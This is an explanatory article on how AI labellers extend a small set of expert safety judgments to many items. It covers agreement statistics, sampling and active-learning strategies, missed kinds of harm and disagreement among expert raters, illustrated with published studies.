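# Reliability of safety labels that AI extends from a small set of expert judgments

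## How a few expert judgments become many labels

A safety label is a short verdict on a piece of content, for example that a conversation shows signs of suicidal intent or that an advertisement breaks a platform's rules. Companies that run AI systems and online platforms need such verdicts on thousands or millions of items. Psychiatrists, chemists, policy specialists and other experts are best placed to give them, but they can judge perhaps a few hundred, so a machine extends their judgments to the rest. The cases that experts label by hand make up the *seed set*. The classifier or language model that labels the rest is the *labeller*, and its verdicts on cases no expert has judged are the *extended labels*. The technique is also used outside safety. The much-disputed estimate that 47 percent of US jobs are at high risk of automation, for example, was based on 70 occupations that researchers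 had labelled by hand.

Expert labels are scarce mostly because they take so long. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked three doctoral candidates to judge AI answers to 173 hazardous scientific questions. Each question took 1.47 hours on average, or about 254 hours for one pass through the set, and every round of review added 0.62 hours per case. Even quicker judgments take many hours in total. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), a study of chatbots in mental-health settings, reports 5,324 human ratings that took 218 hours and cost $10,528. More than a third of that money went to calibration and training rather than the main round of rating.

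Machine labels cost far less than expert labels. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) paid $1.05 per thousand posts to have the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 grade suicide risk. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) put the cost of machine-written marking schemes for clinical documentation at roughly a thousandth of the cost of clinicians' own. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects, and seven said cost or time kept them from using experts regularly.

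The shortage is worse when the content experts need to label is rare. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) reports that under 1 percent of the ads in Google's live traffic are clickbait. An expert who reviews 500 random ads can therefore expect to find fewer than five. The labels also go out of date as policies change and new kinds of bad ads appear.

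Extended labels are mainly used to filter content as it passes, train models, score evaluations and estimate how often harm occurs. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) studies one kind of filter, the probe, which is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and needs so little compute that it can check every message in real time. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers the other three uses. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and used them to teach ChatGPT how to respond. In an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the new model scored 92 percent compliance and its predecessor 27 percent. OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15 percent of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning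 or intent. A California law in force since January 2026 now requires operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal ideation by evidence-based methods, and yearly reports to the state begin in July 2027.

### From expert intent to use

The labels are meant to capture *expert intent*, the judgment experts would give on a case if they examined it carefully and with full information. Nobody can observe this intent directly, so someone has to turn it into a question or a written policy. Experts answer the question on the seed set, a labeller extends their answers to the remaining cases, and someone acts on the resulting labels. Part of the experts' intent can be lost at each of these steps. Harvey and colleagues argue that labelling is a form of measurement because expert intent can't be observed directly, and they adopt four stages from social science: defining the concept, building an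 instrument for it, applying the instrument, and checking the measurements.

Expert agreement depends a good deal on how the question is worded. When Li and colleagues asked their experts to rate how harmful an answer was overall, on a scale from 1 to 5, agreement was only 0.568 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When they asked how executable the answer was, meaning whether a reader could carry it out, agreement rose to 0.811. Their explanation is that some experts give more weight to ease of execution and others to the size of the possible damage, and a single score hides that choice. But executability alone doesn't measure harm, because a flawless recipe for something trivial is also highly executable. Li and colleagues therefore need a second question, about how much the answer adds to what is already public, to bring the scores close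 to what "harmful" meant.

What raters see also matters. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed was collecting ratings of how clear websites' terms of service are. He could strip out the page code, which risked losing bold type and font size, or leave it in and make the text harder to read.

A seed set records the judgments of particular experts. Krishnan and colleagues took 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and one psychiatrist sorted them into four levels of severity. Two other psychiatrists also rated 20 of the posts, and the three ratings of each post were never more than one level apart. That is encouraging, but the other 496 labels come from one person, who saw only the post and had no interview, patient history or knowledge of what happened afterwards. A clinician who met the patient might well decide differently, so even a perfect copy of these labels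 would fall somewhat short of expert intent.

Developers build the labeller in three main ways. They can train a classifier on the experts' seed labels and run it over the remaining cases. They can use self-training, in which the classifier labels new cases and is then retrained with its own predictions (*pseudo-labels*) mixed in as if experts had given them. Or they can give a language model the written policy, often with a few labelled examples, and have it label each case. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model built for this third method, which takes the developer's policy as input at the time of use. Krause and Chang combine methods by starting with a prompted language model, sending experts the cases on which it seems most uncertain, training it on their answers, and repeating the process.

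A labeller trained on too few seeds learns almost nothing. Wu and Wei trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and found that, with few labels, the probes performed near chance on every model. Getting halfway from chance to a model's best result took 8,200 labels on a model with half a billion parameters, but only 240 on one with 72 billion. On these figures, a few hundred expert labels can achieve a lot, but only with a large model. The task used matched pairs of true and false statements, with little room for dispute about which was which, so rare and contested harms may well need more labels.

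Before an AI labels cases that no expert has seen, it can be tested on expert-labelled cases that are new to it. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), which sorts software vulnerabilities by the kind of attack they allow, lets the language model label new entries only after it has shown agreement with the analysts on entries whose labels they already know. This test is useful only to the extent that the new cases resemble the old ones. When a new type of scam appears, the labeller keeps applying the old pattern, and the resulting labels look the same as reliable ones.

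The last loss happens when people use labels for a purpose they cannot support. Krishnan and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service, which scores messages for self-harm, against their psychiatrist's four levels. The service separated the two lower levels from the two upper ones well. But in one version of the test, it put 69 of the 123 third-level posts into the fourth level. At the third level, the writer is considering a method or has access to one, while the fourth covers actual or imminent attempts. Confusing these two levels hardly matters when deciding whether to show a crisis line, but it matters a great deal when choosing between a prompt evaluation and an ambulance. The test is partly responsible for the errors, because Krishnan and colleagues chose by hand the cut-off scores that turn the service's output into levels. They also note that OpenAI designed the service to flag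 content, not to grade risk.

### Reliability and validity

Labels are *reliable* if the same case gets the same answer when it is labeled again or by another rater, and *valid* if that answer is the one the experts meant. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) attributes low reliability to random error and low validity to systematic error. Random error makes results vary from one run to the next in no consistent direction. Systematic error shifts the answers for a given kind of case the same way every time, so they can be consistent but wrong. Averaging many labels reduces random error but not systematic error.

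The MSSBench benchmark provides an example of labels that are reliable but wrong. Its chat portion pairs a user's request with a photograph, and whether the request is safe depends on the photograph. Advice on camera settings for moving trains is harmless for someone overlooking a rail yard but dangerous for someone standing on the track. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, found that one rule matches 82.3 percent of the benchmark's labels: call the case unsafe if the longer side of the image exceeds 640 pixels. That tied or beat six of the seven commercial models they tested. The rule is perfectly reliable, since everyone who applies it always gets the same answer. But it has nothing to do with danger, and a small enough copy of the photograph from the track would count as safe. On a corrected version of the benchmark, in which image size no longer predicts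 the label, the rule did no better than chance.

Language models can go wrong in a similar way. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on judging whether scientific claims go further than their evidence. The models kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of edits that left the meaning alone. But when an edit changed the correct verdict, according to human annotators, the models changed theirs only 31.9 percent of the time. The exact figures may not carry over to safety labels, but the failure doesn't seem specific to scientific claims.

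Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that their labels match the experts' judgments. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) checks whether a model gives the same verdict on a paraphrase or translation, and whether different models give the same verdict on the same text. These are useful tests of reliability because a labeller that fails them cannot be giving the experts' answer consistently, but passing them is much weaker evidence that its answers are right. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), language models agreed with one another about harmful election posts more than human annotators did, which could mean that the models understood the categories better or that they shared the same misreading. Harvey and colleagues stress that human annotators can also agree because they all misunderstand a concept in the same way.

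### Cohen's kappa

The usual score for reliability is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. Suppose two raters sort 1,000 cases. Both mark the same 20 unsafe, each marks another 15 unsafe that the other marks safe, and both mark the remaining 950 safe. They agree on 970 cases, or 97 percent.

Most of that agreement comes cheap. Each rater marks 35 cases in 1,000 as unsafe, a share of 0.035. If they had scattered those marks at random, both would have said "unsafe" on 0.035 × 0.035 = 0.0012 of the cases and "safe" on 0.965 × 0.965 = 0.9312, which makes 0.9325 in all. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved above that level by the most they could have achieved:

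κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.97 − 0.9325) / (1 − 0.9325) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) gives the conventional scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". It also warns that kappa can mislead on rare categories, where it may be low even though raw agreement is high. The warning is fair, but for safety work the low kappa is often less misleading than the high raw agreement. Of the 50 cases here that at least one rater thought unsafe, the two raters agreed on only 20. A rater who marked nothing unsafe would still have agreed with either of them on 96.5 percent of all cases.

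Krause and Chang use kappa throughout, because even policy experts in their field have to interpret and deliberate. Their experts agreed with one another at 0.81 on an easier task and 0.78 on a harder one, while crowd workers agreed with the experts at 0.59 and 0.41. The larger of their two models reached 0.56 and 0.38 after training on between 250 and 450 expert-labelled examples. These scores were clearly higher than the 0.36 and 0.23 it reached with about 100,000 crowd labels, but still far below the agreement among experts. The smaller model hardly improved.

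Other AI labellers agree with experts more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations for the safety of the chatbot's replies. The clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, and a language model agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The higher figure does not show that the model is better than a clinician, because the majority rating of three clinicians is more consistent than one clinician's rating and so easier to agree with.

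### Sensitivity, specificity and the harm rate

Kappa treats both raters alike, so it doesn't show whether a labeller tends to miss harmful cases or flag harmless ones. When a labeller is compared with the experts, two other measures are more informative. *Sensitivity* is the share of cases the experts judge harmful that the labeller also marks as harmful. *Specificity* is the share of cases the experts judge harmless that the labeller also marks as harmless. Their practical significance depends on the *harm rate*, the share of all cases that the experts judge harmful.

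Take 100,000 conversations with a harm rate of 1 percent, and a labeller with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 1,980 | 2,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 97,020 | 97,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The labeller gets almost 98 percent of the conversations right, but flagging nothing would get 99 percent right. It misses 200 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. Of the 2,780 it flags, 1,980 are harmless, because it wrongly flags 2 percent of the 99,000 harmless conversations. If people review the flags, they spend about 70 percent of their time on false alarms, which may be acceptable if it means catching 800 real cases. If a developer instead trains a model on the flagged conversations as examples of harm, most of the examples are wrong.

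The raw result is even worse as an estimate of how common harm is, because it gives 2.78 percent, nearly three times the true rate. Labelling ten million conversations would make that figure more precise but no closer to the truth, because the two error rates would stay the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a raw share is too high when the counted trait is rare and too low when it is common, and corrects it with an *audit set*, a new batch of cases labelled by experts.

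When harm is rarer, a flag is less likely to be correct. OpenAI compares this to medical testing, where even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the harm rate in the example falls to 0.15 percent while the labeller stays the same. It now flags 2,117 conversations, of which 120, or about one in eighteen, are harmful. The share of conversations flagged falls only from 2.8 percent to 2.1 percent, even though harm has become almost seven times rarer.

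## Choosing which cases the experts label

Developers use expert labels to teach the labeller where the experts draw the line between safe and unsafe. They often set some of the labels aside to measure how well it learned or how common harm is. The most useful cases for teaching are often bad for measuring, so the choice of cases matters. There are four common ways to choose them.

| Seeds | What the labeller learns | What the labels can estimate |
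|---|---|---|
| Random sample | The ordinary mix of cases, but little about rare harm | The harm rate and overall accuracy, though roughly |
| Cases the experts are sure about | What obvious harm and obvious safety look like | Accuracy on clear cases only |
| Cases near the boundary | Where the line runs, in areas where the current model is in doubt | Accuracy on doubtful cases only |
| Stratified sample with known probabilities | Each listed kind of case, including rare ones | The harm rate and overall accuracy, after weighting |

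### Random samples and rare harm

In a random sample, every case in the pool has the same chance of reaching the experts. The harm rate and the labeller's accuracy in the sample therefore match, on average, those in the whole pool.

When harm is rare, a random sample may contain few or no harmful cases. At a harm rate of 1 percent, 300 random cases contain 3 harmful ones on average, but the chance of none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and the chance of exactly one is about 15 percent. A kind of harm that makes up a tenth of all harm would be absent from 74 percent of such samples.

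Experts would have to label about 5,000 random cases to get 50 harmful ones. The *SciHazard* experts needed 1.47 hours per question, and at that rate the labeling would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

Developers therefore look for harmful cases, for example among posts that a platform has already flagged. This raises the share of harmful cases in the sample, which changes the scores. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled posts from the social network Bluesky themselves. They judged 2.7 percent of 1,000 random posts unsafe, compared with 83.7 percent of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had flagged. They scored four AI models on F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct. All four reached 0.92 on the flagged posts but scored between 0.41 and 0.60 on the random posts.

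The 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because marking every post unsafe would have scored 0.91 on the flagged posts, compared with 0.05 on the random posts. The random posts give a more realistic picture, but only 27 of them are unsafe, so the differences between models are rather uncertain even with 1,000 labels.

### Cases the experts are sure about

Experts can label clear cases quickly and rarely disagree about them. The researchers who made the 47 percent estimate chose their 70 occupations because they were confident about how to label them. Some evidence suggests that easy examples also work well as training data. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026), translation models improved more when trained on examples they already handled well than on difficult ones, possibly because many of the difficult examples were faulty.

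But a labeller trained only on clear cases may not learn how to label unclear ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the questions in six benchmarks by how thousands of language models had done on them, then split each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty. Training on one level helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened, and training sometimes left a model worse than before. The benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics and science, so the details of the result may not carry over to safety labels.

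Another problem for this method is that, in the same study, human ratings of difficulty had little to do with what was difficult for the language models. An expert who picks only "easy" seeds may be picking cases that are easy for experts but vary in difficulty for the labeller.

Easy cases do the most damage when developers use them for testing. Suppose 60 percent of all cases are clear and the labeller gets 97 percent of them right, while 40 percent are unclear and it gets 70 percent of those right. A test on clear cases reports 97 percent, but the true accuracy is

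0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.862

or about 86 percent. More clear cases won't fix this. Someone who has tested only the clear cases knows nothing about the other 40 percent, so as far as the test goes, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 58 to 98 percent.

Real data show the same effect, though its size varies. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants, and an expert relabelled 120 of them. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3 percent of these comments, and on 96.3 percent of those where the crowd was unanimous. The gain was smaller in *Whose Values?* (2025), where restricting to unanimous cases raised the accuracy of a classifier that decides whether social media posts are comprehensible from 70.3 to 74.0 percent.

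### Cases near the boundary

If a labeller gives an ad a 1 percent chance of being harmful and an expert confirms that it is harmless, the expert's label adds almost no information. A label for an ad at 50 percent is more useful, because either answer will move the line the labeller draws between harmful and harmless ads. In *active learning*, which builds on this idea, developers train a model on the labels they have, use it to choose the next cases for the experts, retrain it with the new labels added, and repeat. The simplest version, *uncertainty sampling*, sends the experts the cases closest to 50 percent.

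This also helps when harm is rare. Actively selected training sets are more balanced than the data they come from. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) gives the likely reason, which is that harmful and harmless cases are more evenly mixed near the boundary than in the pool as a whole. But when two classes overlapped heavily in a simulation from *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (2018), uncertainty sampling needed about as many labels as random sampling to bring the error down to 23 percent. Contested harms may well behave the same way, since experts argue about the cases near the boundary.

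### Google's ad-safety experiment

Krause and Chang used boundary selection to find unsafe ads at Google. Their cycle has five steps:

1. A language model reads a short description of the problem, such as a definition of clickbait, and labels a large pool of ads as clickbait or benign.
2. The researchers group similar ads into clusters, separately for the two labels, and look for places where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one.
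3. Within each overlap, they find pairs of ads that are nearest neighbours but have opposite labels. If the experts can't review them all, pairs that cover more of the pool go first.
4. Experts label these ads. A random part of their labels goes into training the model and the rest into testing it.
5. The retrained model starts the next round. The cycle ends when the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with one another, or when it stops improving.

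They tried this on an easier and a harder task with two small models, Gemini Nano-1 (1.8 billion parameters) and Nano-2 (3.25 billion). For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 crowd labels per task, around 95 percent of them benign. The models trained on expert labels used about 400 for the easier task (450 elsewhere in the same article) and about 250 for the harder one. Testing used another 250 expert labels for the easier task and 150 for the harder one. The scores are Cohen's kappa.

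| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Nano-2, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Nano-2, selected expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Nano-1, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Nano-1, selected expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The smaller model did no better with a few hundred expert labels than with 100,000 crowd labels, but it matched that result with far fewer labels. Both models stopped improving after six rounds on the easier task and five on the harder one, so more labels of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap between the models and the experts.

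It is hard to say how much of the larger model's gain came from the selection, because the two versions also differ in who labelled the ads and in the share of harmful ads, which was about 5 percent in the crowd sets and 40 percent in the expert sets. Krause and Chang don't report a third version trained on a few hundred expert labels for randomly chosen ads, which they would have needed to separate these effects.

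The kappas were also measured on an unusual set of ads. The test cases came from the same boundary pairs as the training cases, and about 40 percent were clickbait, compared with under 1 percent of live traffic. A labeller with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.81 would have a kappa of 0.56 on a set with 40 percent clickbait, the same as Nano-2's. If the clickbait rate fell to 1 percent and the error rates stayed the same, its kappa would drop to about 0.05. But specificity would probably rise, because most ads in live traffic are nowhere near the boundary and are easier to pass. If it rose to 0.995 and sensitivity didn't change, kappa would be 0.66 at the 1 percent rate. The published score is compatible with either outcome, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would do on ordinary ads.

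The "10,000x" in the article's title refers to production systems with bigger models, for which Krause and Chang give no kappas or label counts. In these experiments, the reduction from 100,000 labels to between 250 and 450 is roughly 200 to 400 times.

### When active learning beats random sampling

The evidence from other tasks is mixed. Some of the largest reductions in labeling come from small classifiers. In *LLM on a Budget*, Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds and needed up to 80 percent fewer labels than with random sampling. Their method selects cases randomly, but favors those the classifier is more uncertain about. They added the randomness because plain uncertainty sampling can keep selecting cases from one noisy stretch of the boundary and ignore the others. However, the labels came from a language model, and experts may be less consistent near the boundary.

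Active learning also tends to help when some classes are rare, but the choice of strategy matters a lot. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on deliberately unbalanced data. On one dataset of questions to be sorted by type, with a tenth of the pool labelled, random sampling gave 83 percent accuracy averaged over the classes. A strategy based on the model's confidence gave 91 percent, and one called DIRECT gave only 63 percent. A developer who picks the wrong strategy can do much worse than random sampling, and needs extra labels to find out which strategy is wrong.

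Random sampling is more competitive with active learning when the pool is already rich in relevant cases. Hakimi and colleagues first had a language model remove comments unrelated to immigration. Among the remaining comments, none of four active-learning strategies reliably beat random sampling, whether people or language models supplied the labels. With human labels, uncertainty sampling averaged an F1 of 0.658 over the rounds, compared with 0.647 for random sampling. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this result may not hold for an unfiltered pool, where most of the work is finding the relevant cases.

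Active learning seems to help less with large pretrained models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection when language models of up to 7 billion parameters learn from preferences between answers, although it tested only one selection strategy. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and tried five ways of picking difficult examples. Random selection was often as good or better.

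They attribute this to how well each selected subset covers the training data. To measure coverage, they sorted the data into clusters and compared each subset's distribution across the clusters with that of the full data. Random subsets always matched best, and worse matches went with lower accuracy, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. They then clustered the data and took one example from each cluster. This did about as well as random selection on the question sets, but it beat every other method on a much more varied collection of training data when the budget was small.

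*Active Few-Shot Learning for Text Classification* (2025) reports that a method that mixed representative cases with uncertain ones beat random sampling on average. Such a mix may partly explain why the Google cycle worked, since Krause and Chang prioritized pairs spread widely over the pool.

When harm is rare, experts labelling a random sample spend most of their time on harmless cases, which is a strong reason to choose cases deliberately. But the model that extends their labels is now often a large pretrained one, and picking the hardest cases has a poor record with such models. A developer who has already filtered the pool of cases should probably try a random or evenly spread sample before building a more complicated method.

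### Harms the first model never surfaces

An active learner can miss an entire kind of case. *DEUCE* (2025) describes this as the *missed cluster effect*, which researchers first recognised in text classification in 2006. The effect begins when the seed cases contain only some kinds of harm. The first model learns those kinds and confidently marks the others harmless. Because it is confident, the others are never sent to experts as boundary cases, and the next model makes the same mistake.

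The first seeds are often lopsided because people find them by keyword. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, give the example of news about contraception. Articles that use the term "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic views, even though the term seems precise. People can't search for the missing cases because they would first have to know what those cases are.

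Silcock and Löwe tested this using social media comments, of which 1.34 percent were hate speech against religious groups. They started with 100 labelled comments, including 50 hateful ones that all targeted Muslims. A small classifier then chose 100 more comments to be labelled in each of ten rounds. After the last round, they measured how much hate speech the classifier could find against Muslims and against religious groups not targeted in the starting comments.

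| Selection method | Missing religions: hate found | Muslims: hate found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the boundary | 2% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Random | 17% | 49% | 0.13 |
| Least like the labelled cases | 55% | 53% | 0.16 |

Boundary selection did worse than random sampling even on hate speech against Muslims, so the missing groups don't fully explain its poor results here. The best method, discriminative active learning, trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones and sends the experts the comments that look least like those already labelled. It found 101 hateful comments for labelling, 94 of them about the missing religions. Fewer than one in five of the final classifier's flags were correct, whichever method chose the comments to label.

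A single overall score can hide the gap. Anyone choosing by F1 would have picked a variant of the winning method that had the highest F1, at 0.18, but found only 37 percent of the hate speech against the missing religions.

This failure doesn't always happen. When Silcock and Löwe ran a similar test on news articles, with sport missing from the first seeds, every active strategy found between 86 and 91 percent of the sports articles, compared with 56 percent for random sampling. They suggest that a few labelled sports articles were enough because the topics were easy to separate. Their hate-speech test was also extreme, since real keyword searches rarely return only one group. However, rare, loosely defined harms are much more like hate speech than sports news.

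Google's cycle could fail in the same way. It sends an ad to the experts only if a close neighbour has the opposite label. If the first model labels a whole type of clickbait benign, those ads have only benign neighbours and the experts never review them. The test cases come from the same pairs, so these mistakes would not lower kappa. Krause and Chang's results don't show whether this happened.

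Drawing seeds only from posts that an existing moderation system has flagged is no safer, because it excludes every unsafe post the system missed. Bluesky's own system had caught only 12 percent of the unsafe posts in Majumdar and colleagues' random sample. They also collected 1,000 unflagged posts that resembled flagged ones and judged 35 percent of them unsafe.

Pinterest tries to counter this in the expert-labelled set it uses to judge its moderators and AI models. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict whether an item belongs to the existing set, then give priority to the items that look least likely to belong. They also divide visual content into 256 clusters and track how many contain at least one labelled item. The set deliberately includes a larger share of rare and borderline cases than Pinterest as a whole,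 so its raw figures don't describe the platform.

### Stratified samples with known probabilities

A developer can oversample cases that are likely to be harmful and still estimate how common harm is, provided that every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The developer divides the pool into strata, for example by topic, language or a first model's risk score, and samples more heavily from those where harm is likely. The developer then weights each label by the inverse of that case's chance of selection.

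Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are harmful, and a rough first model puts 5,000 conversations, including 700 of the harmful ones, in a high-risk group. Experts label 150 random conversations from this group and 150 from the other 95,000. They can expect to find about 21 harmful cases in the first sample and 0.5 in the second, compared with 3 in a simple random sample of 300. This gives the AI labeller about seven times as many examples of harm to learn from.

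The harm rate estimate counts each label from the high-risk group as 33 conversations and each label from the rest as 633. On average this gives the correct rate, 1 percent, but a single sample can be well off. If the experts find 21 harmful cases in the first group and none in the second, the estimate is 0.7 percent. One harmful case in the second group raises it to 1.3 percent. The method is very good for finding harmful examples, but with only 300 labels its estimate of the harm rate is imprecise.

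Pinterest applies the same principle to far larger samples when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Each item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small constant keeps that chance above zero even for items that score as safe. In three policy areas, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times compared with selection by views alone. Because the risk scores never serve as labels, inaccurate scores make the estimate noisier but do not bias it. Pinterest uses a language model to label the items, but the weighting would work the same way with experts.

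The weights also affect a labeller's measured accuracy. *MUSE* (2026), a safety evaluation of language models, included more of the rare kinds of answer because a random sample would have consisted mostly of refusals. An AI judge agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.61 on that sample, and at 0.67 after the researchers weighted the answers to their real frequencies. In the raw sample from the example above, harm is seven times too common, so a labeller trained on it is likely to flag too much unless its developer weights the training cases or raises the cut-off.

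How well stratification works depends on the list of strata. A kind of harm that nobody thought of will mostly fall into the large remaining group, where experts label few cases, so a seed set of a few hundred will probably miss it. It still has a known chance of being sampled, and a larger sample will eventually include it. Keyword searches offer no such assurance, because a harmful post that contains none of the keywords will never reach an expert, however many labels the developer pays for.

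## Collecting the experts' labels and handling their disagreement

Once a developer has chosen the cases, the wording of the question determines what the experts' labels mean. Experts can call each case safe or unsafe, grade it on a scale, or pick the better of two AI answers.

### What the question asks

Even for a yes-or-no question, experts need to know what they are judging and how bad it has to be to count. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge a chatbot's last reply in conversations where users had tried to provoke it. Each rater answered 16 questions, and a single "yes" made the reply unsafe. The questions ranged from whether the reply could enable serious and immediate harm to whether it promoted a brand, so a reply could be labelled unsafe for either reason.

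*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some of these raters judged the whole conversation instead of the last reply. They marked a conversation unsafe when the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. A labeller trained on their answers would learn to flag good refusals as unsafe.

A graded scale keeps more information about severity, but experts then have to agree on where each grade begins. Merging two grades improves agreement only if the raters disagreed about which of the two applied. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, had three medical students judge whether 2,800 AI answers addressed patients' questions. With the options "yes", "partially" and "no", agreement was 0.347 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Cohen's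 kappa for three or more raters. Merging "partially" into "yes" raised it to 0.545. The same change didn't help when the students judged whether answers drew on general medical knowledge, where agreement went from 0.159 to 0.147.

Developers often use comparisons between two answers to train and rank chatbots. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these preferences also show which answers are safe, using 26,804 comparisons by at least 736 clinicians. In about 5,200 of them, the clinician also scored both answers for harmlessness, from −2 to +2. The preferred answer was rated less harmless in 4.0 percent of these comparisons and equally or less harmless in 46.0 percent.

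Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, but their figures suggest a closer link than that. They imply that the preferred answer scored higher on harmlessness in 54 percent of comparisons and the same in 42 percent. So when the two answers differed in harmlessness, clinicians preferred the safer one about 93 percent of the time. This may somewhat overstate the link, because a clinician who likes an answer may also score it as safer.

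The larger problem is that comparing two answers doesn't show whether either is safe. If both are dangerous, the expert still picks one, and if both are harmless, the choice depends on something other than safety. The model that clinicians preferred most received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0 percent of ratings, compared with 7.2 percent for the runner-up, though the models did not all answer the same questions, so these rates are not a fair comparison between them. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Comparisons can help a developer choose between two answers, but someone who needs safety labels should ask experts about safety directly.

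### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Experts can give different answers even to a well-worded question. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses, 90 from each of four language models, to invented mental-health messages. The messages varied in severity and in how openly the writer described the symptoms. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and discussing practice ratings. They then independently rated each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it, for 8,640 ratings in all.

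Jafari and colleagues measured agreement mainly with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which divides the variation in the ratings by where it comes from:

ICC = V(responses) / (V(responses) + V(raters) + V(rest))

V(responses) is the variation due to real differences between the responses. V(raters) is the variation due to some raters being stricter overall than others, and V(rest) is all other variation, including slips and disagreements about particular responses. The ICC ranges from 0, where ratings are unrelated to the response, to 1, where they depend only on the response. Values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor.

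| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
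| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Averaging several experts' ratings improves reliability, but slowly. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, developers would need about 8 psychiatrists to reach an ICC of 0.75 on active listening and about 32 on boundaries. Few could afford that, and the result would be the profession's average opinion, which might not match any single psychiatrist's standard.

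The ICC may overstate the disagreement, because it is also low when the responses are all about equally good and there is little real variation for the raters to detect. The psychiatrists' marks usually differed by only about half a point in mean absolute deviation, the measure Jafari and colleagues used. One of the three, Rater C, averaged 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5 on the two harm factors, so those marks had little room to vary. But such ratings are still of little use to a developer who wants to separate safer responses from more dangerous ones.

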